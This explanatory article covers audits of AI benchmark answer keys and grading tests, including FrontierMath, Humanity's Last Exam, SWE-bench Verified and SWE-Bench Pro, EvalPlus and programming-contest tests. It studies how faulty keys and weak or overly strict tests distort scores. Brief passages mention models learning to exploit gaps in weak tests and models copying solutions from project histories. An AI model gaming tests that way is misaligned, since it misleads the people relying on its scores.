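Sampling chance can't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. If 42% of all problems were faulty, and the second reviewers had looked at only 20 and caught every fault, the chance of finding no more than one (5%) would be about 1 in 3,500. A larger sample would make that chance even smaller.

Another possibility is that the early problems were good and the later ones were bad, since the benchmark kept growing after November 2024. But if half of the 350 problems had an error rate of 5%, the other half would need a rate of 79% to bring the total to 147. Epoch may also have applied a stricter standard in 2026. This could account for part of the difference, because its changelog gives the number of corrections but not their severity. It's hard to believe that a stricter standard accounts for most of the difference, since Epoch called the errors critical.

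The reviewers most likely missed errors that were already there. If the true rate was near 42%, they caught roughly one faulty problem in eight. The PhD students who checked research reports for Huang and colleagues did much better on errors planted in their own fields, but they were comparing claims with published papers. Checking the key to a FrontierMath problem properly means solving the problem. A reviewer who doesn't have days to do that will probably read the author's solution and ask whether each step looks right. A reviewer reading this way tends to accept the author's assumptions and can easily miss a dropped case or a slip in a long computation.

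In 2024 nobody had a cheaper way to get a second solution. The best models solved less than 2% of the problems, so a mismatch between a model's answer and the key was almost no evidence that the key was wrong. Once models could solve most of the problems, mismatches became rare enough to be worth having an expert check.

### When the experts' own solutions were wrong

TheoPhysEval was built with a strong model available from the start. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for calculations related to current research, with answers that were easy to verify, hard to guess and absent from the literature. Many contributors adapted a result from one of their own papers. In one case, the published paper dealt with black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem was to calculate a similar quantity in four dimensions. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the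 old calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before AI agents became available, other experts would have needed several days.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. At first, several more of its answers did not match the key, so Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts who had supplied those problems. In every case the expert's solution contained a subtle error, and the model's answer matched once the expert had corrected it.

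The contributors who made these errors were world experts working on problems they had chosen, often with code they had already written for a closely related case. The errors were found because a second solver had independently worked through the whole calculation, at a cost of a few dollars at most. Few benchmark builders could afford to pay a second specialist for a day's work on every question.

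Comparing answer keys with a model's answers reveals only the errors on which the model and the expert disagree. If both make the same mistake, the item looks sound. Different solvers do sometimes make the same mistake. On the black-hole problem, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both copied the published five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. The model can also be the one that is wrong. When Chandra and colleagues took away web access, GPT-6 Astra failed three more problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible to solve. A disagreement is a good reason to recheck the key, but someone still has to find the mistake.

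It can be hard to decide what counts as a defect. One example is the only problem that GPT-6 Astra failed even with web access, which was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution involves some play on the terms in the prompt, but they kept the problem because researchers often have to work with imprecise descriptions and sometimes have to bend the rules. No model solved it. Another auditor could reasonably call the prompt underspecified and remove it, and GPT-6 Astra's score would then be 49 out of 49.

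### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In mathematics and theoretical physics, experts can usually settle a dispute by redoing the calculation, but many questions in biology and chemistry depend on what researchers have observed, and the literature may be thin or contradictory.

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in the questions of Humanity's Last Exam while testing its agents on it. It then examined the biology and chemistry questions using human review and AI analysis. FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers to be incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

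Phan and colleagues responded by revising their paper and running their own check on a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. They found a disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. The two groups did not examine exactly the same questions, but the second figure is close to FutureHouse's, so much of the dispute may have been about how to treat questions on which experts disagree.

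Each approach has a bias. FutureHouse relied on published research, but Humanity's Last Exam allowed questions based on unpublished research, and a literature search cannot confirm those answers. Phan and colleagues let question writers reply to reviewers, and a writer has a motive to defend a doubtful answer. Even the lower figure means that nearly one answer in five was still in dispute after several experts had discussed it.

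Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions, judging the question, the stored answer and the rationale (the written solution) separately. Outside experts gave the first verdicts. Several AI models then attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts used this evidence to decide. Only 668 questions (27%) passed unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and in-house experts chose or combined them while trying to preserve what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

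Some of the revisions changed only the rationale, which graders ignore, so the 73% figure does not mean that 73% of the keys were wrong. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many revisions mattered for grading. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 9.95 percentage points across all text-only items and by 38.04 points on those whose question or answer had changed. If its accuracy on the other items stayed the same, the changed ones made up 9.95 ÷ 38.04, or about 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the comparison, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

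The audit's repair stage covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can reproduce an answer. Zhai and colleagues left most questions in engineering, the humanities and the social sciences unresolved. These account for many of the 689 uncertain questions, and they may or may not be sound. In mathematics the reviewers could usually reach a verdict, and among the questions that failed the first stage they judged 60% of the stored answers valid and 37% wrong. In the keys that Zhai and colleagues revised, wrong answers were much more common than incomplete, ambiguous or badly formatted ones. They made up about 70% of answer defects in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

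Grok 4.1 answered 43% of the revised questions correctly, compared with 29% of the corrected benchmark as a whole, and GPT-5.2 answered 52%, compared with 43%. The revised questions may have been easier, because the organisers screened questions against models and an easy question could get through if its key was wrong. Models also helped to check the answers and propose the repairs, so some keys may have moved towards answers that models tend to give. The overall average also includes the uncertain questions, and any wrong keys among those would lower it. The scores alone aren't enough to separate these effects.

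### Why the error rates are not comparable

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used datasets, and at least 6% in ImageNet. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, which paid online workers then checked. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues had people re-examine 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contained an error. They called the corrected set MMLU-Redux. *Omni-MATH-2* (2026) revised a collection of 4,428 competition problems by hand and edited 14.6% of them.

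Put side by side, the figures seem to show keys getting steadily worse as questions get harder.

| Benchmark | Questions covered | What the auditors counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Labels that an algorithm flagged | Labels that online workers confirmed as wrong | At least 6% |
| MMLU | 5,700 questions across all subjects | Wrong keys, unclear questions and similar faults | 6.5% |
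| Omni-MATH | All problems | Problems edited | 14.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Biology, chemistry and health sample | Expert disagreement after discussion | About 18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Biology and chemistry | Answers incorrect or misleading according to the literature | About 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | All questions | Questions not confirmed as released | 73% |
| FrontierMath | All problems | Problems corrected or removed | 42% |

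Harder questions probably do have more errors, but the table can't show how many more, partly because error rates depend on which questions auditors choose. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, nearly nine times the rate for MMLU as a whole, so an audit of virology alone would have greatly overstated the benchmark's error rate. Auditors who start from questions that models fail will also find a high rate, because a wrong key can cause a correct answer to be marked as a failure. OpenAI found faults in 82 (59.4%) of 138 SWE-bench Verified items that its o3 model often failed. Those 82 items are 16% of the full set of 500. The other 362 items were not part of the audit, so the true share for the whole set is at least 16% but could be well below 59%.

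Auditors also differ in what they count. An edit to Omni-MATH might supply a missing figure needed to solve the problem, or it might only tidy the text. For FrontierMath, Epoch counted errors that it considered critical. A single audit of Humanity's Last Exam gives 73% when counting every question not confirmed in its released form, but about 26% when counting only changes that could affect a grade. Comparing the 73% with FrontierMath's 42% would wrongly suggest that Humanity's Last Exam was in much worse condition.

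The judges' skill matters just as much. Online workers can tell whether a photograph shows a cat, but they could not have checked the problems in FrontierMath. Professional mathematicians checked those problems, and their second reviews put the error rate at 5%. A later review with AI assistance, followed by more human work, put it at 42%. A low reported rate can therefore mean either that a key is accurate or that its checkers could not find the errors. To distinguish the two, researchers need to estimate how many errors the checkers would catch, for example by planting some, as Huang and colleagues did. None of the rates in the table comes with such an estimate.

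## Hidden tests that reject correct solutions

Unlike people who write answer keys, the developers whose tests ended up in SWE-bench didn't write them to grade other people's work. They wrote each test to confirm that their own change worked and to warn colleagues who later broke it. Nobody was going to submit a different fix, so a test could call a new function by the name its author had just chosen, or compare an error message word for word. That precision is useful inside a project, where developers want to check any unplanned change in behaviour. But the benchmark uses the same tests to grade fixes by models that have never seen the original. *SWE-ABS* (2026) attributes weaknesses in SWE-bench's grading to this difference in purpose, because a test that confirms one patch may not separate all the correct patches from the incorrect ones.

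Developers often decide what a fix should do in a long discussion after the first bug report, and OpenAI notes that the resulting descriptions, code and tests do not always match. The prompt gives the model only the description, but its fix has to pass the tests.

### How a correct fix fails

In July 2026, OpenAI defined an overly strict test as one that enforces an implementation detail the prompt doesn't specify, so it fails patches that do everything the prompt asks. It defined an underspecified prompt as one that leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce and that a developer could not reasonably infer, and a misleading prompt as one that points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. In February it had called overly strict tests "narrow", and had described underspecified prompts in terms of the tests, calling tests "wide" if they cover more than the prompt does.

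The SWE-bench Verified item pylint-4551 has an overly strict test. Pylint checks Python code and includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter `a` marked as text, the user wanted the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`. The developers put part of their fix in a new function named `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name.

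Suppose a model's patch reads the type hints and draws the right diagram, but names its new function `read_type_hint`. The test file imports `get_annotation`, which doesn't exist in the patch, so Python stops with an import error before running any of the file's tests. A test with no result counts as a failure, so the patch fails and the grader never checks the diagram. Jimenez and colleagues tried to exclude such items from the original SWE-bench, but this one remained, and OpenAI's reviewers later accepted it into SWE-bench Verified.

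In sympy-18199, the prompt is underspecified. SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers *x* that satisfy

*x*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *p*),

meaning that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *p* divides *a* exactly, then *x* = 0 is a solution, and a user reported that the function missed it. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` did not return 0. A developer can fix this by adding a check for that case.

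But the pull request closed three issues and also made the function work when *p* is composite (a product of smaller numbers), which takes more mathematics. To solve *x*³ ≡ 8 (mod 35), for instance, a program can solve the equation separately for 5 and 7, then combine the results to get 2, 22 and 32. The prompt contains only the report about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, found 12 items in SWE-bench Verified whose pull request resolves several issues although the prompt describes only one.

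A misleading prompt can make a model fail a task over a single character. One task in SWE-Bench Pro is to write code that turns entries in a table of contents into text. The prompt specifies the exact spacing, and its examples have one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the examples fails.

Sometimes the original fix was wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Flipt's developers had mistakenly made the condition "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". They later corrected it, but the benchmark's tests date from before the correction. One test requires the condition to be false for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, even though 3 is not in the list. Wang and colleagues identified 14 items in SWE-bench Verified whose pull request introduced a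 bug that developers later had to fix, so the hidden tests for those items may enforce the bug.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI conducted the audit described earlier to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It selected the 138 items that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one.

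They found material faults in 59.4% of the items. OpenAI considered these faulty items extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or person to solve. The item counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Main fault | Share of the 138 items | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce specific implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functionality that the prompt does not describe | 18.8% | 26 |
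| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 items make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is only a floor because the audit left out the other 362.

The 362 unaudited items are probably much sounder. Wang and colleagues read all 500 items together with the discussions behind them, and found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 68 (13.6%). The rate was 41.2% among the 34 items that none of 131 agents on the public leaderboard had solved, but 5.7% among those that more than 100 agents had solved. The AI judges used by Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the items that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, and 5% of those that at least nine in ten had solved. If about 1 in 20 of the unaudited items is also faulty, the benchmark has roughly 100 faulty items in total, or 20%.

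In the 2024 screening, a serious objection from one of three reviewers was enough to remove an item. OpenAI reports that reviewers flagged 61.1% of the candidates for tests that might reject valid solutions. Many faults still survived because all three reviewers had missed them or considered them minor. The reviewers were not necessarily experts in the projects they were judging, and it takes some imagination to look at a working fix and think of a different correct one that the tests would reject.

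METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took a more favourable view of the tests in March 2026. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study in which maintainers, the people who run open-source projects, reviewed only AI-written patches that had passed the tests. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected the patches that failed, and called this assumption fairly reasonable.

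METR and OpenAI used different standards of correctness. A maintainer can refuse a patch that does exactly what the user who reported the bug asked for. In the scikit-learn item described earlier, a user complained that the library ignored a setting, and the developers decided to phase the setting out, so they might well have refused a patch that made it work. But a model given only the complaint has no information about that decision, so failing its patch is weak evidence of how well it can fix bugs.

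### The replacement had the same problem

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks from 11 projects, written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. To guard against underspecified prompts, its builders supplemented each task's problem statement with a list of requirements and a description of new interfaces, which can include the names of functions that the tests call.

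*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks and urged people not to switch. The most common fault was tests that checked too little, but some tasks, like the Flipt one, would fail a correct solution. A commenter on the post who had audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

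In May 2026, the company Datacurve released an audit of SWE-Bench Pro alongside its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had an interest in the result. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the trials it reviewed. The figure counts attempts by models, and it includes both correct solutions that were rejected and incorrect ones that were accepted, so it does not give the share of tasks that reject correct solutions.

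OpenAI published its own audit in July. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the whole public set and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and could read the project's code, run tests and study how models had failed. A researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI also assigned five experienced engineers to each flagged task. The engineers formed a view from the prompt, tests and gold patch before seeing the pipeline's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%.

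Both totals include tasks whose main fault is that the tests check too little and let wrong solutions pass. These made up 4.1% of the benchmark in the agent-assisted review and 9.4% in the engineers' review. Without them, about 170 tasks (23%) remain in the first review and 180 (25%) in the second. The two reviews therefore found similar numbers of tasks that are unfair to correct solutions, and most of the gap between 200 and 249 came from weak tests. Both counts may miss some faulty tasks, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

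A model can sometimes pass a broken task. By July a leading model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks, but if the 170 broken tasks had been impossible to pass, no score could have exceeded 77%. The model must have passed at least 26 of them, either by making the choice the tests happened to require or by remembering or copying the original fix.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark in June for a different reason: some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

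### Scale AI's repairs

Scale AI, the data company that maintains SWE-Bench Pro, released a corrected version in October with the AI company Reflection AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed another 89, for a total of 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. But 228 of the repaired tasks needed changes only to grading files or to facts about the environment, and many of those changes narrowed the set of tests that the grader runs.

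The faults OpenAI described account for a smaller share. In 141 tasks, the tests required behaviour, names or files that the instruction did not mention, and in 15 the instruction contradicted the tests. That makes 156 tasks, or 21%, close to the 23–25% calculated from OpenAI's audit. Only 25 of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements fixed faults that the team's AI-assisted audits flagged and engineers confirmed. The other 94 came from a final review of the whole set, which suggests that OpenAI's filter could have missed some too.

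Grading software can also reject correct work even when the tests are fair. In another Flipt task, every correct patch has to update a sample settings file, and the hidden tests come with their own changes to the same file. The old grader could not apply those changes over the model's edit, so it failed the patch without testing it. Such conflicts had caused 44 runs by two models to fail. In 16 of the removed tasks, the list of tests that a patch had to pass included a whole file, so one unrelated or unreliable test in that file could fail a correct patch.

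### Fair inference or defect?

Tests may fairly check some requirements that a bug report leaves out, since no report states everything. A developer who fixes a crash should know to keep the rest of the program working, follow the project's conventions and handle closely related inputs. Auditors disagree about how much a developer should be expected to infer, which accounts for part of the difference between their figures.

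| Auditors | When an unstated requirement is a defect | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A developer could not reasonably infer it | At least 16% | 23–25% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | At least one reasonable, correct fix would violate it | 23% | 35% |
| Wang and colleagues | A maintainer had to ask for it, or later discussion changed it | 14% | – |
| Dan and colleagues | A hidden test checks the behaviour, but the instruction omits it | – | 21% |

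The shares include contradictions and some other mismatches between prompts and tests, so they don't isolate the effect of each rule.

Aggarwal and Hu's judges sort the tests' requirements into those settled by the prompt, those settled by convention or existing code, and those left open. A single open requirement is enough for a flag if a reasonable fix could violate it, even if most developers would happen to satisfy it. In django-16667, a tool for selecting dates crashed when a request contained an enormous year, month or day. The only request in the report is that the tool stop crashing, but the test requires it to return the text "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values would fail, even though the tool already handles other invalid dates that way, which strengthens the case that the test is defective.

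Other cases are less clear. In their instructions to the judges, Aggarwal and Hu give an invented example of a fair inference. A bug report complains that `round_half(2.5)` returns 2.0 instead of 3.0, and the tests also require −2.5 to become −3.0. But two common rounding rules both turn 2.5 into 3. Rounding halves away from zero turns −2.5 into −3, while rounding halves up turns it into −2. Unless the project's code or documentation showed which rule it used, a developer could defensibly choose to round up and fail the tests.

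An auditor therefore needs to see the code. OpenAI gave its agents access to each project so that they could distinguish real omissions from ambiguities that nearby code resolves. Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the prompt and the tests, so they may have flagged some requirements that a convention settles and missed others that the code makes unreasonable. Aggarwal and Hu measured how often the judges flag sound items on SWE-bench Verified but had no items known to be sound from SWE-Bench Pro, so their 35% for Pro is less certain than their 23% for Verified.

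Wang and colleagues used the project's own records, counting an issue as incomplete if a maintainer had asked for missing information. They reasoned that a model can't reasonably be expected to understand a report that confused an expert on the project. In one SymPy item, for example, the reporter supplied essential code only after a maintainer requested it. This rule depends less on an auditor's opinion, but it misses choices that maintainers can make without asking the user, such as how to word an error message.

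The test for astropy-13033 requires an exact error message, although the user had asked only that the message name the missing columns. Wang and colleagues put this item in a separate category for unstated literal text and found no others like it among the 500. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 78 items in which the tests accept only one of several valid choices, such as a particular message, order or value.

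Dan and colleagues avoided much of the argument by leaving less to infer. They require the instruction to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution implements it. In one task, Vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses, had to use the name of a Mac application's folder when it could not read the application's own name. Two of the four AI systems tested followed the instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". The original instruction also said to preserve names exactly, apart from trimming spaces, so even a Mac developer who would normally drop the ending had a reason to keep it. Once the instruction mentioned removing ".app", all five systems in a later comparison solved the task, which none had solved before.

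Dan and colleagues checked each repair by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, write code from the new instruction alone. They kept the repair only if the code passed the hidden tests. This is better evidence than another reviewer's opinion, because the engineer has to make every choice the instruction leaves open. But one success shows only that a competent reader can satisfy the tests, and another competent reader might make a different reasonable choice and fail.

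Stating every requirement also has drawbacks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticizes "requirements inflation", in which the added requirements describe details of the original fix that no test checks. One instruction for Tutanota, an email service, specified which block of code to change inside which function. Scale AI's engineers rewrote it to describe only how errors should appear to the rest of the program. Even a list limited to behaviour removes some of the work of a real developer, who has to discover a project's conventions by reading its code. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that leaderboards publish the hidden requirements that their tests depend on, which would let readers judge whether a failure was fair.

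Requirements that favour no particular solution are hard to write. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent study each project's code as it was before the fix and list criteria that any correct patch could meet. A second model then scored patches against the list without running them. When a passing and a failing patch for the same task were compared, the passing one scored higher about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Some disagreements between the scores and the test results came from hidden tests that did not match the task. But among patches that passed the tests, those resembling the original fix scored higher, especially on criteria about which files to change, even though the agent had never seen that fix.

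The alternative is to loosen the tests. Aggarwal and Hu asked Claude Opus 5.5 to do this for 108 flagged items in SWE-bench Verified, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the reported problem. Of these, 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also had the model loosen tests in 79 items that neither judge had flagged. For those items, 29% of the failed patches now passed.

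Most of the patches that passed in this comparison came from five items. Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few from each and found that, in four of the five, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original tests had covered. Solvers could fairly be expected to infer that related case. Even some of the changes to flagged items made the tests too lenient. One rewritten pylint test accepts any absolute path that names pylint, so a patch that returned the wrong location, such as `/tmp/pylint`, would pass.

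## Hidden tests that accept wrong solutions

Wrong patches can also pass developers' original tests, because any set of tests covers only a few of the inputs a program may receive.

### What a passed test shows

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty. A model writes:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
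```

The hidden tests run the function on the lists [4], [2, 6] and [1, 2, 6] and check that it returns 4, 4 and 3. The function passes all three tests, but it crashes on an empty list because it divides zero by zero.

The three passes still rule out a function that returns the total, the largest number or the median, but they leave every other list untried. Even if a list could hold at most three whole numbers from 0 to 99, there would be 1,010,101 possible inputs, and this function would be right on all but one.

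More tests help, but how much depends on how rare the fault is. If a program fails on a share *p* of inputs, and a tester picks *n* inputs at random, the chance that every test misses the fault is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When 1% of inputs cause a failure, three random tests miss the fault 97% of the time and 300 miss it about 5% of the time. For the averaging function, even 1,000 random lists have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including the empty list. Experienced testers therefore deliberately try empty lists, repeated values and the largest permitted inputs.

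Developers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Coverage doesn't help here because the first test alone runs every line of the function, and the fault is a line that the model left out.

### Differential testing

Someone has to work out the expected output for each hand-written test, which keeps the number of tests small. Differential testing removes that work. A program generates many inputs, runs both the submission and a trusted reference solution on each one, and reports any input on which their outputs differ.

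For the averaging task, a generator might start from the input [4] and delete the only item. The reference solution returns 0 for the empty list but the submission crashes, which exposes the fault even though no one had thought to test that case.

A disagreement still needs examining, because the submission may be correct. The reference may contain the mistake, or the generator may have produced an input that the prompt rules out, such as a list containing a word. The prompt may also allow both outputs, as in the earlier example of players with tied scores. Agreement doesn't prove that the submission is correct, because the outputs also match if the submission and the reference contain the same mistake.

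### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

The best-known demonstration of the method on language models used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that raised the average to 764.

EvalPlus first gave ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and prompted it to write difficult new ones, about 30 per task. A simpler program then altered these repeatedly, for instance by adding 1 to a number or by removing or repeating an item in a list, to make up to 1,000 more. For 83 of the tasks, Liu and colleagues wrote conditions, such as *n* > 0, so that EvalPlus could throw out inputs the task didn't allow.

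GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. So 20 of the 145 GPT-4 solutions that HumanEval had accepted were wrong, or about one in seven.

In one HumanEval task, a function must return the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's solution sorted the items and then converted them to a set, a Python structure that doesn't preserve order. It passed the tests because small sets of small numbers often come out in order anyway, and HumanEval's inputs happened to produce such sets. When both lists were [6, 8, 1], the function returned the items in the wrong order.

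Liu and colleagues also tested how few inputs they could keep while still catching the wrong solutions, and found that code coverage was a poor guide to the strength of a set of tests. Tests chosen to run all the branches that the full set ran lowered GPT-4's score only to 86.0%, about a fifth of the full drop. Tests chosen because they caught small bugs planted in the reference solution lowered it to 82.9%. The most useful tests were those that had caught other models' wrong solutions. About 14 of these per task lowered the score to 78.7%.

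Liu and colleagues also found 18 defects in the reference solutions by writing their own version of each one and comparing it with the original. HumanEval's solution for checking dates was missing a pair of brackets, which made it treat the 31st of every month as invalid. None of the original tests included such a date, so the mistake had not affected any scores. But if EvalPlus had used that solution, its new tests would have failed every model that handled 31 December correctly.

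### Programming contests

In a programming contest, entrants write short programs that must give the right output for every permitted input within a time limit. Contest sites run each program on hidden tests. Researchers have collected thousands of contest problems to train and evaluate models, but the tests are harder to obtain. Codeforces, a popular contest site, cuts off any test longer than about 400 characters when displaying it, so anyone copying the tests misses the large inputs that expose slow programs.

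Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured how often hidden tests accepted wrong solutions while they were developing an early system for solving contest problems, described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. From each dataset, they picked 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and checked one accepted solution to each by hand.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted solutions that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
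|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests, before adding tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after adding tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The rates depend on the model as well as the tests. Li and colleagues let a small model try each HumanEval task 200 times and each CodeContests task up to a million times, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass. GPT-4 had one attempt per task in the EvalPlus experiment, and a smaller share of its accepted solutions were wrong. The samples are also small. The 4% in the last row is two wrong solutions out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

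Li and colleagues cut the share of accepted solutions that were wrong from 62% to 4% by adding tests and dropping problems that still had too few. They made new inputs by randomly altering existing ones, ran 30 correct solutions on each, and kept an input only if all 30 gave the same output. Nearly half of the accepted solutions were still either wrong or too slow, probably because altering a short input seldom produces the very large one needed to expose a slow program.

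Many of the added tests were invalid. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked 1.18 million of them and found that only 67.1% obeyed the rules stated in the problem. For example, a problem may state that a network contains no loops, but a random alteration can easily create one. They also ran 1.72 million contest entries already known to be right or wrong. For more than 4,000 of about 10,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct entries, both because some inputs were invalid and because the dataset stored only one answer for many problems that have several. Almost all the affected problems must be in the CodeContests training set, since the sets used to evaluate models contain only 282 problems. Weak tests do harm in training too, because a model rewarded for passing them learns to exploit their gaps.

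Newer benchmarks rely more on the contests' own tests. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises an earlier benchmark, LiveCodeBench, for weak tests that let wrong programs pass. It uses 584 problems from leading contests that publish their complete tests afterwards. Before such a contest, a coordinator and at least two expert testers typically try to get faulty or slow programs past the tests, and strengthen the tests until no known one passes. This is a much better safeguard than random alteration, though it covers only mistakes the testers thought of or had seen.

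Contest entrants often find wrong programs that the tests accepted. Some sites let them "hack" an accepted program by submitting a valid input on which it fails. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses a collection of entries from one such site, the Universal Online Judge. The collection includes 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests before community members hacked them. Because it was built around failures, it can't be used to estimate what share of accepted programs are wrong, but it shows that experts' tests miss some wrong programs.

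Hackers can read the program they are trying to break, which gives them an advantage over people who write tests in advance. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the same advantage. For example, the agent can check whether a program mishandles networks with unconnected parts by running it on two isolated points. Once it has found a weakness, it can write code that produces an input with 100,000 points. A hack counts only if the input obeys the problem's rules, the reference solution handles it and the target program fails. Shi and colleagues had expert programmers inspect 600 of the agent's inputs, and all were valid and exposed a real failure.

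This kind of search targets a program's own weak points, so passing its tests is better evidence of correctness than passing tests chosen without looking at the program. But different submissions are then run on different tests. For a fair comparison, an evaluator has to add each input that makes a program fail to the shared tests and rerun every submission, as *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) suggests.

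### Wrong patches in SWE-bench

A contest program reads and writes text, so generating inputs for it is fairly easy. An input for a SWE-bench patch might be a database, a web request or a chart, and whoever adds a test has to write code that fits the project. The gold patch can still serve as the trusted reference.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied differential testing to patches from the public SWE-bench leaderboards. GPT-4o read the issue, the existing tests and an outline of the project, then chose the files, functions and lines where new tests belonged and wrote the tests. The researchers ran these tests on the gold patch and on every submitted patch that had passed the original tests. When a submitted patch behaved differently from the gold patch, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were at fault. Using GPT-4o cost an average of $1.60 per task.

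One item comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. A submission from IBM removed the missing values from the *x* and *y* columns separately, then raised an error if the columns no longer had the same length. In the original test, both columns had missing values and were still the same length after the removal, so the patch passed. In the new test, only *x* had missing values, so the patch raised an error when it should have ignored the incomplete pairs and fitted the curve to the rest.

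| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks with insufficient tests | 23 (7.7%) | 26 (5.2%) |
| Patches that had passed those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Of these, patches the new tests showed to be wrong | 170 (28.4%) | 92 (15.7%) |

SWE-bench Lite is a 300-item subset of SWE-bench that is cheaper to run. The paper's total of 345 wrong patches exceeds the table's 262 because it also counts patches exposed by fixing the software that reads test results from a log. The corrections changed some positions on both leaderboards.

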